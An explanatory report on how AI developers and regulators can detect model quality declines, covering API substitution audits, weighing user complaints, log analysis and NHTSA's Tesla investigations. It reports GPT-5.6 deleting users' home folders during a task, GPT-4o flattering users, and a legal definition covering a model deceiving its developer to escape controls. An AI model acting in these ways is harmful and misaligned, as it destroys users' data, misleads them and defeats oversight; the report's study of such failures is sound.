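Some users suspect that answers have become worse because a company secretly switched to a cheaper model, but a quality score can't show whether that is the cause. Researchers have developed separate tests to detect such switches, mostly aimed at companies that resell access to other developers' models.

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run the genuine model and compare its answers with those from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by ranking the service's answer among several from the genuine model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. The method can also detect a compressed copy of the genuine model.

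*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a more recent method, which sends a service five prompts 50 times each and compares the spread of answers with earlier ones from the claimed model. These 250 requests were enough to detect all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models, including those between models from the same family. The test covered services that replaced every answer, but a reseller could save money less conspicuously by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model.

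*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this partial substitution. The auditor calculates how surprising each returned answer is according to the genuine model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is a token's surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens, H is the average surprisal under the model's probabilities at that point, and σ² is its variance. An honest service may use a different temperature or system prompt, which tends to shift the scores of all its answers together. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the z scores center on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores follow the bell curve, 200 genuine answers should include about 0.3 that score above 3, on average. The auditor sets the alarm threshold by running the genuine model under many legitimate settings.

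An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges. When one request in ten went to another model, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 services the researchers considered honest. If one service in 20 cheated and every honest service had a 6.9% false alarm rate, only about 43% of the flagged services would be cheating, even if the test caught every cheat.

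The method was worst at detecting an older release of the same model, a substitution users often suspect. With answers of up to 400 tokens, it detected the older release 69% of the time when it came from one supplier but never when it came from the developer's own platform. After the researchers set thresholds that allowed for legitimate settings, two earlier methods, including the rank test, detected no 10% substitutions in the main short-answer comparisons.

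Legitimate changes to a service are the main source of confusion in this field. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on coding services, criticises earlier methods for comparing a service with the claimed model in only one configuration. Under these methods, a provider that changes its system prompt or sampling settings can appear to have switched models.

These audits are harder when the weights are secret, as they are for Claude and GPT. An outsider can compare a reseller with the official service, but has no independent copy to check the official service against. They can still watch the official service for changes. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly requested a single token and its probability, and found suspected changes at seven of ten providers. This method works only with services that reveal those probabilities.

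*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a test that needs only the text a model returns. The test uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally probable, so even a slight change to the model can alter which one appears. The researchers found such prompts for 53 of 93 endpoints, checked those endpoints once a day for 23 days, and identified changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year on average.

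Such prompts are useful for the same reason as benchmark tasks whose results flip easily, but they too show only that a model has changed, not whether it has become worse.

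## How developers should weigh reports against tests

When complaints rise but evaluations find no problem, a developer has to decide whether to investigate before anyone knows if there is a defect. The decision depends on how likely a defect is, how much harm it would do and how much work it would take to check.

### When to investigate

A developer should investigate when:

probability of a defect × harm avoided > cost of looking

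The harm avoided is the part of a fault's total harm that investigating now would prevent. If a fault costs users $2,000 a day and investigating now would end it 20 days sooner than waiting, the harm avoided is $40,000. If engineers have only an even chance of finding the cause, the expected harm avoided is $20,000.

An investigation is worth its cost when the probability of a defect is at least the cost of investigating divided by the harm avoided. In a hypothetical example, investigating costs $10,000, each defect has a 1% probability before anyone complains, and each independent report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

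| Symptom | Harm avoided | Probability needed | Independent reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deletes users' files | $800,000 | 1.25% | 1 |
| The model's answers are too curt | $40,000 | 25% | 9 |

A single report raises the probability that the model has the reported problem from 1% to 1.5%, which is enough to act on if the model may be deleting files. Nine reports of curt answers raise the probability of that problem from 1% to 28%.

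In July 2026 OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted files, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. The deletions happened most often when users had given the model full access to their computer without protective barriers. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. If OpenAI had waited for hundreds of reports before investigating, hundreds of people would have lost their files.

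Drug regulators have withdrawn medicines partly on evidence similar to user reports. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports, which describe individual patients, were part of the evidence for 71% of withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. Regulators have relied on them less since 2000. The review covers only drugs that regulators withdrew, so it doesn't show how often such reports were wrong.

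The obvious objection is that, at a threshold of 1.25%, about 79 in 80 investigations would find nothing, and engineers might stop taking them seriously. Developers can limit the harm from false alarms by starting with cheap checks. Comparing a complaint with a list of recent changes might cost $100. Even if that check has only a one in ten chance of finding the cause of the curt answers, it is worth doing once the probability of a defect reaches 2.5%, which takes three independent reports.

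### What makes a report worth more

A distinctive symptom, such as the stray Thai characters in Claude's answers, can be much stronger evidence of a fault than a complaint that a model is dull. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone calls a model "dull" in every week with a defect and in 80% of weeks without one. The likelihood ratio is only 1.25. If reports of answers that switch language mid-sentence appear in 60% of weeks with a certain fault and 2% of other weeks, the ratio is 30.

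OpenAI found such a fault in autumn 2025. Complaints about Codex, its programming tool, had increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September. The company's own use of the tool and its main product metrics showed no immediate evidence of a decline, but it assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they traced the language switching to a bug in how the servers restricted the model's choice of tokens. OpenAI believes the bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, which is too few to change an average score much.

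A report that gives an exact time and version helps developers narrow the list of possible causes. Knowing that a decline began on Tuesday afternoon in one version of an app, rather than just "recently", may reduce the candidates from dozens of changes to one or two.

Developers often don't ask for these details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, such as through a website, the API or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. A longer form makes reports easier to sort but discourages people from sending them. The researchers' own form requires six answers and asks further questions only when they apply. A feedback command inside the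 product can work better still, because the software can attach the version and server, which the user may not know.

The most useful reports let an engineer reproduce the problem. A Codex release on 1 October 2025 removed settings that some programs rely on to find shared code for fast arithmetic or for using a graphics chip. The programs often kept working but ran much more slowly, so users noticed only that Codex "felt slow". In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the programmer johnzfitch describes a report sent to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, which identified the change responsible and included timings and steps to reproduce the fault. One calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

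Few users can write a detailed technical report, so developers who respond mainly to such reports will tend to find the faults that affect skilled programmers and miss those that affect everyone else. The analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions got attention partly because a director at AMD filed it, but all the sessions reflected one user's way of working. Developers should therefore try to reproduce a random sample of vague complaints themselves. They should also judge how serious a problem is separately from how detailed the report is, since someone whose files have vanished may be unable to explain how it happened.

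Drug safety offers some evidence that the quality of reports matters as well as their number. The centre that analyses the World Health Organization's side effect reports used to select cases for review only by whether a side effect was reported with a drug more often than expected. In 2014 it began using a score that also rises when reports are complete, recent, include a written account and come from several countries. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) found that reviewers confirmed six signals among 194 cases chosen with the new score (3.1%), compared with 19 among 1,592 chosen by the old method (1.2%). Six signals are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and the centre changed its staff and review process at about the same time.

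### Ten reports or one

A spread across countries is useful because doctors in four countries are unlikely to have copied one another. If ten users notice a fault independently and each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, we can multiply the ratios:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

If a defect has a 1% probability, and each user report is 1.5 times as likely when the defect exists as when it doesn't, ten independent reports raise the probability to 37%. If nine of the ten only repeat the first user's post, they add nothing, and the probability rises only to 1.5%. If the ten reports come from three separate observations, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the probability rises to about 3.3%.

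Developers can rarely be sure which reports are independent, but dates help, because a complaint made before the story spread can't have been prompted by it. Later complaints can still add evidence if they contain something the original post did not, such as a log from the user's own session, but a shared screenshot or a "same here" adds very little.

In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user says Codex keeps hanging and asks whether there is an outage. Another says it gets stuck on simple tasks, a third says it has been almost unusable since its general release, and a fourth writes only "Me too". They agree that Codex is worse, but they may be describing several different problems, and few of the replies give a version or time.

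Polls have the same weakness. About 720 voters in Android Authority's poll said that Gemini had got worse, but Reddit threads had already spread that view. If we treated those votes as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.05, the combined ratio would exceed a thousand trillion, which implies more confidence than any poll of this kind could justify. Walker also reports a more specific complaint from the threads, that users could barely tell Gemini's premium tiers apart. Google could test that by sending the same prompts through each tier.

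An organised campaign is an extreme case of echoing. A thousand accounts that post the same complaint at a campaigner's request count as at most one observation. Developers can guard against this by counting failures in session records instead of posts, since a thousand failed sessions are harder to fake than a thousand comments. But they shouldn't dismiss the complaint because of the campaign, because the first person to post may have found a real fault.

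### What a clean test is worth

A clean test lowers the probability of a defect only as far as the test could have detected the reported symptom:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − chance of detecting the fault) / (1 − false alarm rate)

Suppose ten independent users report that a model forgets instructions after a long break. The developer runs its general evaluation, which starts a new session for every task and so has only a 10% chance of detecting this fault. It then writes a targeted evaluation that resumes old sessions and has a 90% chance of detecting it. Both evaluations have a 5% false alarm rate. All these numbers are invented.

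| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the latest evidence | Probability of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| No complaints | – | 1% |
| Ten independent reports | 58 | 37% |
| Then a clean general evaluation | 0.95 | 36% |
| Then a clean targeted evaluation | 0.11 | 5% |
| Or a targeted evaluation that finds a decline | 18 | 91% |

The clean general evaluation barely changes the probability that the forgetfulness is real. If forgetfulness has the same 25% threshold as curt answers, the developer should keep investigating after the general evaluation but can stop after the clean targeted one. If users had reported deleted files instead, even the 5% probability that remains after the targeted evaluation would justify more work.

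Running the general evaluation ten more times would not help much either. Every run starts new sessions, so they would all miss the same problems. Ten clean results, like ten repeats of one post, would add little evidence beyond the first.

When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its engineers evaluated every version of the program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline. The fault that johnzfitch later reported had arrived in version 0.43, but it affected only computers with certain arrangements of shared code. OpenAI also found that response times had improved, although users complained of slow tasks. The fault slowed programs on the user's own computer, so faster servers were no evidence against it. Nobody knows how many of the complaints it explains.

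Targeted tests can mislead too, especially when developers run them only once. *Test Before You Deploy (2026)* describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but random variation in the model's output could produce the same result. Repeating the test on the old and new versions would help distinguish these explanations.

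### The investigation in order

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. If a symptom is severe, the developer should immediately reverse a suspect change for all users and study the cause afterwards.

1. Collect the version, time and session behind each complaint. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had processed it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It also encouraged more people to use the command, so a rise in reports afterwards was no sign of more faults. Comparing report rates between groups of servers in the same week avoids this problem.

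2. Compare the dates with a log of all changes to the model, serving system and product layer. This is easier when fewer things can vary. OpenAI removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off, and was removing 80 more. AI models can also help to search the code. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the code behind its reasoning-deletion bug, the model found the fault, while Opus 4.6 did not.

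3. Compare affected products with unaffected ones. If people who use an app complain and API users don't, the product layer is the first place to look. The same logic applies to hardware. OpenAI found slightly worse results on some older machines, and data on which users kept coming back gave some support to the finding, so it stopped using those machines.

4. Reproduce the problem on the public build, with the settings that customers use. OpenAI moved all its employees to the customers' version of Codex for the investigation. Anthropic's similar promise covers only part of its staff. Even then, employees' computers and habits may differ from those of customers.

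5. Write a test for the symptom and keep it. Lee, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFITE*, describe an IBM system in which a thumbs-down leads an expert to decide whether a complaint needs a permanent test. Other language models then score each new version's answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software (2026)* recommends rerunning a fixed set of such tests whenever the model or its prompts change.

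6. Reverse the suspect change for a random share of users, without telling them which version they have. Both groups will have read the same posts and have equally high standards, so these can't explain a difference between them. With 20,000 sessions in each group, a fall in failed sessions from 11% to 10% would be more than three times its standard error. The developer should count the reported symptom, not thumbs-up clicks, which could favour a version that flatters people.

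7. Publish the result, even if it is negative. OpenAI wrote that it had found no "conclusive large issue" and listed what it had checked, along with several smaller faults. Users could then see which explanations it had tested and which remained open.

The permanent tests in the fifth step need enough tasks to detect a change. The sample in *GRAFITE* has 110 tests for 20 issues, an average of 5.5 each. On six reasoning tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67% and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored zero. If this means that four passes became failures, the result is as likely as a fair coin landing heads four times in a row, which happens about 6% of the time. Even a drop to zero would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The process will also miss faults that users like, because it begins with a thumbs-down.

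AI developers should update users before an investigation is finished. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), the software executive Rajesh Jethwa argues that the developers who use these tools most value updates during an incident, including confirmation that someone is investigating. Announcing an investigation may prompt more complaints, so the company should record when it made the announcement and give later reports less weight unless they contain new details.

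### Promises after each failure

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run in more places, and better tools for investigating community feedback without sacrificing privacy, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Better tests of the serving system might not have caught the 2026 product-layer faults. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in the article, thought Anthropic relied too heavily on evaluations and lacked unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. A unit test could have checked directly whether Claude Code deleted old reasoning once or on every turn.

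In April 2026 Anthropic added a promise to gradually release any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, and to observe it for a time before launching it more widely. This resembles the randomised comparison in the sixth step, but happens before most users can be harmed. It works only if the company chooses the first users at random and compares their problems with everyone else's.

After an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI said it would let testers' doubts block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This is sensible because delaying an update for a few days usually does little harm, while a bad one can reach hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI also said it might let volunteers try some models before launch. Their comments could reveal new problems, but volunteers may be unusually tolerant of faults, so their average ratings would be a poor guide to other users'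 experience.

### What conversation logs can add

Logs are a useful check on reports because they include people who never complain. Reading them raises privacy problems, whereas a user who sends a conversation through a feedback command has at least chosen to share it. To find wider patterns, Anthropic uses Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, and the tool groups the answers. Researchers see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations.

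Anthropic (2026) let three outside institutions design studies with this tool, each using about 250,000 conversations. One sample covered the period before and after a model release. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists how often Claude corrects itself as an example of a question the tool can answer. Self-correction is also one of the measures in the analysis of 6,852 sessions, so Anthropic could check whether the rise in one user's records also appeared across many users. With 125,000 conversations on each side of a release, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% in the share with a given symptom would be about three and a half times its standard error. But people may bring harder tasks to a new model, so the rise alone would not prove that the model was worse.

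The tool can also measure problems that users seldom report. An automatic classifier found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*. The share was 25% when the conversation was about relationships and 38% when it was about spirituality.

These percentages depend on the questions. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will always find something, so the appendix recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from an Oxford group because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. In a separate check of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that more than 90% of those its classifier labelled as creating or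 modifying code had changed code. There is no similar automatic record of whether Claude's advice was good.

Privacy rules also limit which faults the tool can find. It drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, so it may miss rare but serious failures. Anthropic says it never uses the tool to analyse an individual customer's behaviour, so an engineer who wants to know why one person's files vanished still needs that person's report. The three studies also excluded business and API customers.

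Campaigners could try to distort the results by planting conversations. Anthropic considers this impractical because outsiders don't know the question or the sampling dates, and planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large number. But during a complaint wave, campaigners could guess both. Sampling accounts instead of conversations would limit how much any one account could contribute.

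Developers can't rely on the coherence of a model's replies to detect a drop in accuracy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning (2026)* tested whether automatic measures could warn of a decline without knowing the correct answers. In long conversations, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, but the measures of coherence and stability improved because the replies remained coherent and became more alike. A log monitor for falling quality scores would have missed the decline, but a user who knew the right answer could have reported it.

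## How regulators should use reports about AI

Vehicle regulators already handle user reports about AI. Many cars now have driver assistance software that interprets camera images or radar signals, then steers, brakes or accelerates while the driver supervises. If the software brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the owner can complain to NHTSA, as owners did about GM's ignition switch.

Jones and colleagues found that the number of periods their statistical alarm flagged for complaints rose rapidly from 2020 for three kinds of car feature: forward collision avoidance, lane departure and back-over prevention. Owners described false collision warnings, unexpected braking, unwanted steering corrections and features that stopped working after a software update. They attribute the growth to wider adoption. They didn't adjust for the number of cars with these features or the miles people drove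 with them, so the features may have become safer per mile while complaints rose.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

In November 2021 NHTSA began receiving more complaints that Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y braked on the highway for no apparent reason, which owners called "phantom braking". The agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints from the previous nine months and estimates that the investigation covered 416,000 vehicles. In a letter requesting data from Tesla, NHTSA (2022) reported that the number of complaints had risen to 758 by 4 May.

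The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without a recall. By then the investigation covered 695,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, while Tesla had 25,731, nearly 22 times as many. Neither set included a report of a collision. A typical complaint described a car slowing by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes.

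Owners were right about the symptom and probably about the trend. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a change in mid-2021, when the company switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of this fall, but complaints had also risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage, so some of the fall may be due to fading publicity.

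A researcher who judged complaints by whether a recall followed would count this wave as a false alarm. But NHTSA closed the case because it judged the danger low, and wrote that the closure "does not constitute a finding" that no safety defect exists. Tesla had changed its software within weeks, while the investigation took more than four years. The agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in eight months.

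### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025 into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that can drive on city streets but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The most common allegations were that cars ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic.

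The evidence came from owners' complaints, news stories and crash reports that manufacturers must file with NHTSA. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) explains that, since 2021, a standing order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving.

| Source | Incidents | Crashes | People injured |
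|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' complaints | 44 | 3 | 5 |
| Manufacturers' crash reports and news stories | 14 | 11 | 18 |

Owners' reports and the other sources complement each other. Most owners described mistakes that had not ended in a crash, so they would not appear in crash reports. Most of the known injuries were recorded in the other sources. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that investigators might be able to reproduce the problem. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there.

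By December the agency had 62 complaints, about one for every 46,000 vehicles. That ratio is a poor measure of how often FSD runs a red light, because some owners never use the system and many incidents go unreported. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off. It also asked for every related complaint, field report and lawsuit, the software version in each incident, the results of internal tests, and all relevant changes to the system. Tesla could face a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not answer properly.

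Complaint counts are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Suppose one version of the software draws 40 complaints over 400 million miles and the next draws 60 over 1.2 billion. Complaints rise by half, but the rate falls from 0.10 to 0.05 per million miles.

Getting these figures takes time. The original deadline was 19 January 2026. In early March, Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer one question because of the volume of data, and NHTSA (2026) agreed. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a further partial extension on 20 March.

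### What lets a regulator act on a complaint

Five features of vehicle law help NHTSA turn complaints into findings. It would learn much less if it could only read the complaints. AI law has only partial equivalents of these features.

| Vehicle regulation | Closest equivalent in AI law |
|---|---|
| A public database of complaints | None for AI models; California will publish only anonymised summaries of serious incidents |
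| Manufacturers must hand over claims, complaints and field reports | The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models |
| Anyone can petition for an investigation | Anyone in the EU can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act |
| Government engineers and a test centre | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models; Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 |
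| Power to order a recall | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model; the state laws rely mainly on fines |

A public database of complaints helps people outside the agency as well as its staff. A Wisconsin trooper used complaints he found on NHTSA's website to link GM's ignition switch to air bag failures. Nobody can search complaints about AI models in the same way, because most go privately to the developer or are scattered across forums.

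A petition can alert NHTSA to a problem before many people have complained. In September 2026 someone asked the agency to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones, and supplied links to three videos. The agency opened a review within weeks, though only about 1,000 vehicles were involved and nobody had reported a crash (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA uses such reviews to decide whether a full investigation is justified, and aims to finish them within four months.

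NHTSA can also act on a handful of complaints when the possible injury is serious. It reports that it opened an investigation in November 2026 after five reports of magnetic chest clips breaking on children's car seats. In at least one case, a child had put a piece in their mouth.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator all these powers. A person who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. A business that builds products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. But both routes are for alleged breaches of the Act, so a user who thinks a chatbot has become worse at arithmetic usually can't use them.

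### Who must report incidents, and how fast

AI laws also require companies to report certain incidents themselves.

| Law | Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Serious incidents | 15 days; ten for a death; two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
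| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

Frontier models are the most powerful general-purpose models, and the laws define them partly by the computing power used in training. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large developers, also takes effect in January 2027.

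The EU's "serious incidents" include deaths, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first row covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, so it usually excludes ordinary chatbots.

California's threshold is higher. Its critical safety incidents include theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

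SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, with the date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. Few users could explain why something they saw in a chat met the definition. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

Most of the defects described in earlier sections would not meet these thresholds, including Claude's routing error and the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning. GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files might count as serious harm to property in the EU if the losses were large enough, but it would fall far short of California's $1 billion threshold. GPT-4o's flattery is a harder case because it could have seriously harmed someone's health. But a company has to report such harm only once it knows of it and has reason to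 link it to the model, and a user whose delusion the model has encouraged is unlikely to report the harm.

High thresholds make sense for emergency reporting, because a state emergency office responding to the theft of a dangerous model should not also have to read thousands of complaints about models forgetting instructions. But regulators then need another source of information about defects that do modest harm to many people, or grave harm that nobody has yet connected with a model.

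### Where other reports go

In the United States, users can send complaints about AI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC describes these complaints as unverified and puts them in a database that other law enforcement agencies can search. It doesn't resolve individual complaints, but it can use them to choose cases. It can also order companies to provide information without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.

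State attorneys general also take complaints. Many offices forward them to the company and ask for a reply, but a reply only confirms that the company has seen the complaint and doesn't establish that the complaint is correct. The offices check the facts when they open an investigation. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about flattering and delusional answers, and asked for independent audits and procedures for reporting such incidents.

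When companies have a duty to respond to complaints, regulators can collect the outcomes as well as the complaints. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints about banks together with the outcome that the company reports. *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,849 complaints about one bank's cards, of which 1,051 (37%) ended with money or some other relief for the customer. The 37% doesn't measure how many complaints were justified, because the bank decided who got relief and might pay a customer with a weak complaint to avoid a dispute, or refuse one with a strong complaint.

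Public incident databases cover a wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group published reports about the same event. They check that each submission has a source and fits the database's definition of an incident, but they don't inspect the AI system or establish the cause. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news stories about AI incidents, so an entry there shows that the press covered an event.

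Both databases can help a regulator find similar cases at different companies, but they can't show how often a problem occurs because they don't record how many people used a system without trouble. They also include few reports of small declines in quality, such as a model failing to follow an earlier instruction, because these rarely make the news.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a channel for reporting flaws that fall below the legal thresholds. They recommended that outsiders submit standard reports that include steps to reproduce the flaw. They also recommended that developers run programmes for reporting many kinds of flaw and promise not to sue or ban people who investigate in good faith. Under their proposal, a coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might have the same problem.

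This approach borrows from software security, where researchers routinely report vulnerabilities before publishing them. It suits flaws that several products share. If a phrase makes one chatbot give dangerous medical advice, the same phrase may work on others, but the person who found it won't know whom to contact at ten companies.

The comparison with software security has limits. A security researcher can often show that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it once, and engineers can fix a particular line of code. A model may give a bad answer once in 50 attempts, and further training to prevent it may change other answers. People may also disagree about whether an answer is a flaw, as they did when GPT-5, which had a cooler manner, replaced GPT-4o. Standard reports would be more useful if they recorded the number of attempts and how many failed.

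Unless it has clear limits, a promise not to ban researchers could also protect people who want to misuse a model. An open reporting channel may also attract more reports than anyone can check. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their rewards for security reports after receiving many AI-written reports of faults that did not exist.

These are good reasons to limit the promise to people who follow published rules and to ask for evidence, but they don't justify accepting reports only from experts, since other users can supply a session record.

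### Dividing the work

Regulators should use reports to decide what to ask, developers' data to work out how often a problem occurs, and independent tests to establish its cause. The phantom braking case supports the first two recommendations. NHTSA learned from complaints which behaviour to look at, then learned from Tesla's records that it had seen only a small share of the complaints.

However, user reports should not be the only trigger for an investigation. NHTSA has also investigated whether FSD works safely in sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. When it moved this case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, its files contained no owner complaints. It listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, which it had learned of from Tesla and from mandatory crash reports or the news. NHTSA (2026) found further crashes in Tesla's answers, in which the system had failed to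 detect that visibility was poor or had warned the driver too late. Drivers can't report a weakness they don't know about, and some who discover it may be killed or too badly injured to report it.

Reports can also help regulators check whether a fix worked. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses. It had already finished updating the software on 17 November. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after that date, so in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. More driving or closer attention could explain part of this, and the agency would need Waymo's mileage to tell.

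Developers' data also have weaknesses. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. Mandatory reports have gaps too. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but does not regulate manufacturers, concluded that the completeness of the crash data on driver assistance "cannot be assured", according to its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. It also criticised the lack of a standard for what the cars must record. Companies can have parts of the records withheld, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how these redactions limit what the public can learn.

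A regulator should therefore define the numbers it wants instead of accepting a company's own summary. NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a good model. For a complaint wave about an AI model, a similar letter could ask for:

- a dated log of changes to the model, serving system and product layer, with the share of users each one reached;
- the number of sessions each day, by version and by type of access, such as the app or the API;
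- the number of sessions and complaints with the reported symptom, and how the company searched for them;
- all relevant test results, including those that found no decline.

With this information, a regulator could have seen that Claude's routing error grew after 29 August 2025 and mostly affected a small group of users. The regulator should request counts of a specific symptom rather than users' ratings, which favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

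Independent tests are the hardest part to arrange. In the Toyota case, NASA's engineers could examine the cars, but the version of an AI product that people complained about may no longer exist by the time an investigator arrives. Regulators should require large developers to keep each major version, with its system prompt and settings, for a fixed period such as six months. Investigators still could not reproduce every fault, since some depend on particular chips or on how busy the servers are. For those, they would have to rely on the company's logs.

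Most complaints about quality do not justify a full investigation. If a model has become slightly worse at writing poems, customers can switch to another, and the developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Regulators should spend their time on possible injury, large financial losses, deception about what customers are paying for, and faults that users are unlikely to notice.

### Overload, publicity and discouraged complaints

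A regulator that invites complaints about AI may get more than it can read. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 complains in a year. That would be 50,000 complaints about one product, roughly two thirds as many as NHTSA receives about all vehicles, and NHTSA has struggled to screen those. State insurance departments received 259,345 complaints in 2021 and completed 1,474 examinations of companies, or one for every 176 complaints, according to figures that Gao and colleagues cite. One examination can deal with many complaints, so this ratio doesn't mean the other complaints were baseless.

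More complaints don't necessarily bring a faster response. Jones and colleagues mention a simulation study in which a large volume of complaints lengthened the time between discovering a defect and recalling the product.

Software can help sort complaints, but its usefulness depends on the task. Gao and colleagues trained five programs to predict from a complaint's text whether the bank would grant relief. The most accurate program was right 67% of the time and identified only 15% of the complaints that ended in relief. Predicting no relief for every complaint would have been right about 63% of the time. A regulator could more safely use software to group similar complaints, then have people read a random sample from each group and every complaint that mentions serious harm.

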